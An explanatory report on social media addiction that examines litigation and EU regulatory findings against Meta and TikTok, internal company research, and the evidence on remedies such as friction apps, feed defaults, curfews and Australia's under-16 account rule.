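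Spread over ten years, the $17 billion is also small for Meta, at $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Agreeing to pay it is therefore only weak evidence that Meta was at fault. The settlement doesn't clear Meta either, since the states also gave up the chance of winning more.

In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. According to Claims Journal, the jury in that case had found that Meta misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, so the penalty is not evidence about whether anyone is addicted.

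### What the companies' own documents show

According to Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, the company had worked out that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers added that some videos last only eight seconds and that an average user could therefore become addicted in under 35 minutes. The 260-video figure, the best known from TikTok's documents, became public in October 2024, when NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages that Kentucky had failed to black out properly in the lawsuit.

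Kentucky's conclusion is wrong because it assumes that every video lasts 8 seconds, which is among the shortest lengths on the app. At that length, 260 videos do take just under 35 minutes, but at 30 seconds each they would take more than two hours, and a new user might spread them over a week. Kentucky also replaced "habit" with "addicted", a much stronger claim.

The 260 figure may partly reflect who stays on TikTok rather than when a habit forms. If TikTok's analysts simply found that people who had watched 260 videos tended to keep coming back, that is partly because people who dislike TikTok give up long before then. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the 260th video changes anybody, though it is good evidence that the company studied how habits form and wanted to know when they do.

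The complaint also cites TikTok's own research, in which the company linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory and acknowledged that such use interferes with sleep, work and school. It says TikTok tested a prompt that appears after an hour of use and found that it reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok planned to judge the prompt partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

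In November 2025, school districts suing Meta revealed an unpublished company study in a court filing. Meta had worked with the research firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project called Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and blamed the results on negative media coverage of the company, while at least one employee insisted privately that the effect on social comparison was causal. The school districts also say Meta later told Congress it could not quantify harm to teenage girls.

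Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which would reveal little about Facebook itself. This is a reasonable objection to a one-week study whose participants knew what they had given up. But Meta could have addressed it by publishing the result with a warning or running a better study, so it doesn't justify keeping the result private.

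Meta took part in a better study that same year, the six-week deactivation experiment, which reduced the problem Stone describes and still found a small benefit from leaving Facebook. The Mercury results therefore add little to what is known about Facebook's effects, but they matter more to the states' claim that Meta was not candid about what it knew.

In emails from 2014 and 2015 presented at the Los Angeles trial, Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent by double-digit percentages. He testified that Meta no longer operates on such goals. The emails support the claim that Facebook tried to raise use, which few people dispute, but they don't show that the extra use was compulsive.

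Jurors also heard about Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers by Meta and the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision had little connection with how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. Meta's side stressed that the survey concerned how teenagers felt about their use and did not measure addiction. The result is a correlation, and strict parents may be reacting to children who already struggle. Still, the finding raises doubts about a settlement that gives parents control.

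The most quotable documents often provide the least information. In one chat cited by the school districts, a Meta researcher wrote that "IG is a drug" and a colleague joked that they were pushers. The chat shows that some staff were uneasy, but not how many users lose control. Meta complains that its opponents rely on selected quotations.

### The European Union's findings

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. EU regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it fails to do this, and they don't have to prove that its platform injured anyone in particular.

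In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised feed. In its preliminary view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had overlooked signs of compulsive use in its own data. These signs included how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

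How often someone opens TikTok and how much they use it at night are useful signs of compulsive use because TikTok already records them, but neither proves it. Someone who opens the app 40 times a day may be replying to friends. Night-time use is more telling for children, since a 13-year-old watching videos at two in the morning before school is probably losing sleep, whether or not she meant to stop. The DSA doesn't require the Commission to show that her use is compulsive in the sense of being against her own intentions. The Commission faults TikTok for having the data and not taking it seriously.

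The Commission also found TikTok's existing tools inadequate, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and the parental controls take time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, change its recommender system, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings false and said it would fight them.

The Commission's claim that a constant supply of new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode" goes further than the evidence. The Netflix experiment offers some support for the claim in the case of autoplay, but there is hardly any direct evidence on what infinite scroll adds.

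Preliminary findings against Meta followed in July. In November the Commission turned to the content TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows users more and more of whatever they respond to. Users who linger on videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more of them, which the Commission thinks can damage their mental health.

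Unlike the February finding, the rabbit-hole finding depends on content. An endless run of cooking videos could keep someone up all night, but it would not be the kind of rabbit hole that concerns the Commission. In the United States, Section 230 would be an immediate obstacle to a similar claim. The DSA presents no such obstacle because it regulates how a platform manages risk and does not treat the platform as the author of each video.

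All three findings are preliminary, so the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission reaches a decision. The clearest completed case on addictive design is older and smaller, and concerns TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in 2024. The app gave users points for watching and liking videos, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings over its possible addictive effects, and within four months TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The Commission therefore did not have to rule on whether the scheme was addictive.

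### Features, effects or intent

A law against addictive design can ban particular features, or it can prohibit designs that have certain effects. It can also depend on what the company intended. Existing and proposed laws mix these approaches:

| Law | What it mainly turns on |
|---|---|
| California negligence law | The effect on the plaintiff, and whether the company took reasonable care |
| State laws against deception | What the company told the public |
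| California's law on "addictive feeds" | The features of the feed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Serious risks to users, and what the company did about them |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, on deceptive interfaces | The likely effect on consumers, plus a list of banned designs |

California's law, passed in 2024, calls a feed addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer, with some exceptions. Platforms need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a child. The definition is fairly easy to apply, because an engineer can check whether a feed meets it. But it has little to do with addiction, since it could cover a personalised gardening feed that people visit for five minutes a week but would not cover an endless chronological feed that keeps a teenager awake until 3 a.m.

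Under the DSA, regulators judge a design by its effects. The preamble mentions interfaces that exploit children's weaknesses "intentionally or unintentionally", or that may cause addictive behaviour. A regulator therefore doesn't need to prove that a company meant to cause addiction. This standard fits recommender systems because they can learn to exploit a weakness that nobody at the company has noticed. Intent matters more in American courts, where the jury in K.G.M.'s case could add punitive damages only if it found malice, oppression or fraud.

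The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10, as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise "materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "likely" makes this a test of effects that does not require proof of intent. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law.

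Whether Article 10 would cover infinite scroll depends partly on what counts as economic behaviour. Users don't pay to watch another TikTok video, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing consumer law treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a commercial decision. The proposal is partly an attempt to make that guidance binding. If courts accept this reading, a design that makes people scroll much longer than they otherwise would might be illegal even if it involves no false claims. Courts would still have to distinguish designs that distort people's behaviour from better content, which also makes people scroll for longer.

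The proposed Digital Fairness Act relies on a separate proposal from September, the KIDS Act, to establish which users are children. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would ban adverts targeted by profiling where a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, or where the targeting uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. It would not oblige traders to collect more data to identify minors. Neither proposal is law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments could still change the definitions considerably.

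### Free speech, vagueness and weak science

Critics of these cases doubt that design and content can be separated. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that had all its present features but showed only paint drying. If content is what holds people, he says, lawsuits over design are really lawsuits over speech, and platforms will respond by removing lawful material that someone might later blame for their problems.

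Netflix viewers watched for less time without autoplay even though the programmes were the same, so design has an effect. The thought experiment shows only that content is also necessary, since nobody would keep watching paint dry just because of autoplay. A harm can have two causes, and the law often holds someone responsible for one of them. The objection is stronger against claims about ranking, because a ranking is a choice about which posts to show, and stronger still against the Commission's rabbit-hole finding.

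American courts have not decided how far the constitutional right to free speech protects an engagement-optimised feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to promote or remove as a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's. But it did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave and applies no standards of its own. Real feeds respond to behaviour and also apply standards. For example, X's formula predicts how long someone will look at a post, and other parts of its system apply rules against spam and violence.

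In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds take effect while a challenge continued. It blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default, because that requirement regulates what information a platform may display. Meta has since agreed to hide likes from users under 18 across the country. Critics of the lawsuits could fairly object that the threat of enormous penalties brought about a change that the court had stopped the legislature from requiring.

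Age checks create another free-speech problem. To limit teenagers' use, a platform has to know which users are teenagers, and stricter checks may lead it to ask adults for proof of age. Adults with good reason to stay anonymous, such as people seeking advice about an abusive partner, could then have to identify themselves or stop using the platform. A platform can reduce this risk by estimating age from behaviour and asking for documents only in doubtful cases, but it will get more ages wrong and will have to analyse everyone's behaviour.

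The complaint about vagueness is hard to answer completely. Novelists try to write books that readers can't put down, and television writers end episodes on cliffhangers. A company that wants to obey the law needs to know where skill at holding attention becomes addictive design, and "reasonable care" gives it little help in advance. Doctors and carmakers face the same uncertainty, as defenders of negligence law point out, but they have professional standards and decades of earlier cases to guide them, while a designer of feeds has one Los Angeles verdict, which is under appeal.

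A list of banned features would be clearer, but companies could design around it. If a law required a "load more" button after every 20 posts, a platform might make the button so large and easy to press that nobody noticed pressing it. The EU's approach avoids this by making companies responsible for results, but a platform can't be sure it has done enough until the Commission has examined it.

Critics also say the science is too weak to support any of this. Social media addiction is not an official diagnosis, and the average effects in experiments are small. This is a good argument against treating every heavy user as a victim or claiming that a verdict has proved an epidemic. It is less persuasive against night-time rules for children, because if those rules turn out to be unnecessary, a 14-year-old will only have had to wait until the next day to watch videos. Regulators often act on a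 serious risk before scientists have measured it precisely, and here the companies hold much of the data that would settle the question.

The lawsuits may make that data scarcer. A company that studies whether its app harms people creates documents that a lawyer can later read to a jury, so after Kentucky's complaint and Project Mercury, a cautious executive might well cancel the next study. Mandatory research would help to prevent this. The DSA requires large platforms to assess risks, and Meta's settlement sets up an independent research foundation. But CyberInsider reports that the foundation will receive data only from users who consent, and the people who volunteer may not represent those who struggle most with Instagram.

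## Which limits and design changes reduce unwanted use

Courts and regulators can order a platform to change its design, but the order helps users only if the new design works. Some remedies help users keep to their own plans, some change what the feed shows them, and some restrict access by hour or by age. Total time spent on the platform is an imperfect measure of whether a remedy works, because one that cuts someone's use by an hour a day may remove videos she wanted to watch as well as ones she didn't.

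### Reminders

TikTok shows teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day, but they can easily get past it. In a TikTok test that Kentucky's lawyers cited, the prompt cut average use by only 1.5 minutes a day, or 1.4% (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, *States probed TikTok for years*, 2024).

The prompt appeared after an hour of use, so it could reduce only the time after that. For a teenager who used TikTok for 108.5 minutes every day (the average before the test), that was 48.5 minutes, and 1.5 minutes less was a cut of about 3%. The average would fall by about the same amount if one such teenager in 32 stopped at the prompt and the others ignored it.

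According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes. Kentucky also alleges, as quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), that use fell by far less than TikTok had expected and approved, and that the company did nothing to make the prompt more effective. If Kentucky is right, TikTok could have made the prompt seven times as effective without crossing that 10% threshold.

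Other reminders have also worked poorly. The celebrity bedtime videos on a Chinese app increased late-night use. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested the iPhone's built-in tools and found that people began returning to their old habits after a few days.

Reminders can work better when users choose to have them. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users an app called Wellspent. These users chose which apps they found problematic, set their own limits and decided how often a full-screen reminder should interrupt them once they exceeded those limits. They could dismiss every reminder, yet their use of the most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes a day compared with the other group. The plausible range is wide, from 16 to 43 minutes, and the trial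 lasted only three weeks. Symptoms of problematic use, measured with a version of the Bergen questionnaire, did not clearly change.

### Six seconds before the app opens

An app called one sec intervenes earlier, when a user tries to open Instagram or another app they have chosen. It adds a delay, six seconds by default, and then lets the user continue or back out. Grüning and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 280 people over six weeks. TIME reports that participants opened their chosen apps 57% less often. They backed out of 36% of attempts, which implies that the number of attempts also fell by about a third (0.43 ÷ 0.64 = 0.67).

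Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) report in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* that the 2023 research found the option to back out reduced use more than the delay or the message did. However, the participants had just installed one sec, and people who have decided to cut down might have done so somewhat without it.

The best test of the idea on teenagers comes from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). The authority recruited 269 Danes aged 13 to 17 and logged their social media use for two weeks, when it averaged 3 hours 19 minutes a day. It then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of one sec for four weeks:

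- **Waiting:** a six-second pause at every opening, followed by the choice to continue or leave.
- **Planning:** a question at every opening about how long they meant to stay. Anyone who wanted to exceed the plan had to complete a small task first, such as tracing a pattern.
- **Reflection:** two questions at every fifth opening, about why they were opening the app and how they felt.

Waiting cut daily use by 36% and planning cut it by 31%, and both effects lasted for all four weeks. Reflection made little difference, though it interrupted people much less often. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same trial, gives slightly larger reductions of 38% and 34%. The teenagers were about as satisfied with social media as before and felt no less connected to other people. Their well-being did not change, which fits the evidence that many of the extra minutes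 are worth little to users but do them little harm.

These percentages compare teenagers with their own earlier use, because every group received some intervention. The reflection group partly serves as a control, since a general decline in social media use would have appeared there too. A bigger problem is that the authority couldn't check whether participants had linked every app to one sec and didn't track what they watched on a laptop, so some of the missing hour may have moved to unlinked apps or laptops.

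### Why limits that are easy to dismiss do little

A prompt in the middle of a session appears when the temptation to keep watching is strongest. The next video is a swipe away, dismissing the prompt takes a second, and the user won't feel tired until the morning. If she plans to stop at eleven and the app lets her reconsider then, she needs as much self-control as she would without the prompt. Allyn and colleagues quote an internal TikTok document on this problem: "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time".

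Limits work better when users choose them in advance and can't lift them immediately. The optional limits in the self-control experiment cut use by 16%, and changes to them took effect only the next day. The planning version in the Danish trial was less strict, but exceeding the plan still took some effort.

A pause at the start of a session, by contrast, gives people a chance to notice that they had no particular reason to open the app. People open apps dozens of times a day, mostly without any alert. In the Danish study's waiting group, the number of sessions fell by 59% and the average session became 40% longer, as one would expect if the pause mainly removed brief, absent-minded checks. A pause probably does less for someone who opens TikTok at midnight intending to watch and then can't stop.

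The pauses also take time. The 17-year-olds in the Danish trial had been opening social media 82 times a day, and at that rate they would wait about eight minutes a day. An irritated user can switch the tool off, and many do. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues studied Detox, an app that briefly blocks other apps after a period of continuous scrolling. Of its 472 daily users, 252 had turned this feature off or set the threshold so high that it never took effect. When the researchers invited 138 of them to turn it back on, 46% accepted, so some had probably stopped using it without deciding against it.

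Haliburton and colleagues examined 1,039 established users of one sec, who had used it for 13 weeks on average. Their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to restrict fell steeply at first and then levelled off. But they also became less likely to back out when one sec prompted them. The researchers think the remaining attempts were more deliberate, and several users agreed, though another reported simply getting used to the wait. About 27% of users stopped using one sec for at least two days, most often starting on a Friday. The sample was unlikely to include people who had abandoned one sec for good, and one sec's developer was one of the researchers, so these results may overstate how well it works.

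### Ranking by quality and surveys

Platforms can also change the feed itself. Cunningham and nine colleagues from universities, institutes and platforms held a workshop on this with staff from seven large platforms. The resulting paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), discusses three kinds of information a feed can use besides engagement. Quality scores rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or as informative. In surveys, users say what they thought of a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Controls let users give instructions, such as "see less like this".

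None of these signals shows whether a user wanted to stop. Using them can make her time on the platform more worthwhile, but may not reduce it. Their accuracy is also limited. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. People also give most posts four or five out of five, which makes it hard to distinguish good posts from acceptable ones.

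Some platforms ask users at the start of a session about the previous one. They could ask whether the user stayed longer than intended, and then train their ranking to avoid sessions that people regret. This would come closer to measuring unwanted use than any question about a single video.

Ranking changes so far have barely affected people's general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report effects usually below 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those who had its new ranking, which favoured "meaningful social interaction", and those who had gone six months without it. Smaller aims were easier to achieve. When Facebook used posts that people had dismissed to predict what others would dislike, the share of posts that users rated worth their time rose by 3.3%.

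### Why a platform might accept less viewing

A company that sells adverts loses money when people watch less, but loses more when they leave for good. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a group that still had the old ranking. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse by removing some quality scores, including its penalty for clickbait, from a random group's feeds. After a month, these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

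A small difference in retention can outweigh a loss of watch time. Suppose that users of the old feed watch for 60 minutes a day and 2% of them leave each month. A better feed holds them for only 59.7 minutes a day (0.5% less), but only 1.9% leave each month. After n months, total viewing on the better feed, divided by total viewing on the old one, is:

0.995 × (0.981 ÷ 0.980)ⁿ

The better feed overtakes the old one in the fifth month and is 2% ahead after two years. But Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically decide whether to launch a change using tests that last one or two weeks. A team relying on such a test would reject the better feed because it would still be behind the old one.

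This is the strongest practical argument for the year-long holdout experiments that Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run and publish. The researchers would also require platforms to disclose how they measure "long-term value" to users and how they judge the teams that design feeds. But a platform could use retention as its measure of long-term value, and people also return to apps they wish they could leave. In the YouTube example, viewing eventually rose, which may well have been good for viewers but was not a reduction in use.

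### Turning personalised feeds off by default

Giving users more controls is the least intrusive reform, but on its own it is one of the weakest. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of people use the ranking controls. Young Instagram and Facebook users told Meta that changing their notification settings was "overwhelming".

Defaults matter far more. In an internal Meta test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were visible by default. When Meta hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. About 34 in every 100 people therefore kept whichever setting they were given, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they wanted. The 65 in every 100 who turned the counts back on did have a preference, and they could act on it with a few taps.

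Some reformers want to treat personalised feeds the same way, turning them off unless a user asks for them. This default would probably reduce use. In the election study, a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But more people would probably reject this default than rejected hidden likes, because a feed affects everything they see. Making it easy to turn the personalised feed back on would limit the inconvenience to them, provided the app remembered their choice.

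People who don't find the switch could lose a lot. For example, someone who watches videos about restoring old clocks would get little from a feed of whatever is popular in her country, and she may follow too few accounts to fill a chronological feed. The quality of posts may also fall. In the election study, chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking includes quality filters.

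Moehring and colleagues argue that today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. For under-18s, they would make the default a feed designed for long-term value, and require a non-personalised feed only if the platform knows too little about what is good for these users. For adults in the United States, they propose a choice of feeds. A platform could also ask adults to choose when they open an account, with neither option preselected. This would respect people who like personalisation without assuming that everyone who never opens the settings likes it too.

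### Caps and curfews

A hard cap on daily use limits time spent, which is a poor guide to loss of control. A two-hour cap would stop a student from spending a free Sunday on YouTube as she had planned, but would not help her brother, who uses it for 40 minutes every night after resolving not to. Hard caps best suit people who use a platform heavily and against their own wishes.

A night-time curfew targets lost sleep more directly, because late use is more likely to displace sleep. At the rates in the observational studies, removing all screen time in bed might give the Norwegian students about 17 more minutes of sleep a night and the New Zealand children about five. Both estimates assume that screens caused the lost sleep and that nobody would turn to a book or a game instead. A curfew on social media alone would presumably add less sleep.

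The Danish trial suggests a roughly similar effect without a curfew. The overnight gap between participants' last and first use of social media grew by about 15 minutes in both the waiting and the planning groups. This gave them more time to sleep, but the researchers did not measure whether they used it to sleep.

There is less direct evidence on curfews. In the British government's pilot, teenagers with a night-time curfew reported better sleep, but so did those under the other restrictions, and the groups were too different to show whether a curfew works better than a cap. The randomised school trial in Bradford, led by Amy Orben and Dan Lewer, has a much stronger design.

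Under its settlement, Meta will cap use and block access at night for millions of American teenagers. But the default block starts at midnight, which is too late to help a 13-year-old who should be asleep by ten.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following families for two years. It published its first findings in *Early days, early insights* (2026), but the full results are not yet available.

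Between December and March, the share of Australian under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* says the main analysis covered 803 children aged 10 to 15. Most of that age group used social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about what they were doing, GDN Online reports.

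Independent researchers found similar results. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the rule began and three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the rule may have had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures suggest. But the sample is too small for much confidence in comparisons between age groups.

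Weak enforcement explains much of this. About half of the children still using the platforms said that nobody had checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 15% to 19% of adolescents had used a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used someone else's. GMX reports little evidence that they hid their location with virtual private networks, which platforms would have found harder to prevent.

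These results show that a law that platforms barely enforce has little effect. They don't show what would happen if most teenagers left, which is the more interesting question because the case for a ban rests partly on each teenager staying because her friends do. More than four in five are still there, so that reason to stay remains. Australia's government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, and a British minister has promised stricter age checks than Australia's. Stricter checks would test the policy better, but would require more adults to prove their age.

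### Size, persistence and cost

The results are hard to compare because they concern different people and different measures, but the differences between them are large enough to matter.

| Remedy | Size of effect | How long it lasted | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | 1.4% less daily use | Unknown | Almost nothing |
| Limits set in advance | 16% less use | At least 12 weeks | The freedom to change their minds at once |
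| Six-second wait | 36% less use | At least four weeks | A few minutes of waiting, and some quick checks they wanted |
| Lower ranking for trashy videos on YouTube | 0.5% less watch time at first, more later | At least three months | Some videos they would have clicked on |
| Chronological feed on Facebook | About a fifth less time | At least three months | Personal recommendations and some quality filtering |
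| Night-time curfew | Better sleep, by teenagers' own account | One month | Late contact with friends |
| Australia's age rule | About 5% fewer under-16s using social media | Three months so far | Accounts, and privacy where platforms check ages |

A remedy's total effect also depends on how many people use it. If 2% of a platform's users installed an app that cut their use by 36%, total use would fall by 0.7%, half as much as TikTok's weak prompt achieved by reaching every teenager. Platforms could reach everyone by building in the six-second wait, although it would probably have less effect on people who hadn't asked for it, and they would probably resent it more.

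Platforms have little reason to do this voluntarily. In the Danish trial, the wait cut time on TikTok by 42%, or 51 minutes a day. According to Kentucky, TikTok would have reconsidered its own prompt over a reduction less than a quarter that size.

As a compromise, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments require platforms and phone makers to set default time limits that users can adjust or turn off. The defaults would reach the many people who never look at their settings, and a student who wants to watch four hours of YouTube on a Sunday still could. But for the limits to work at midnight, any change to them would have to take effect only the next day, as in the original experiment.
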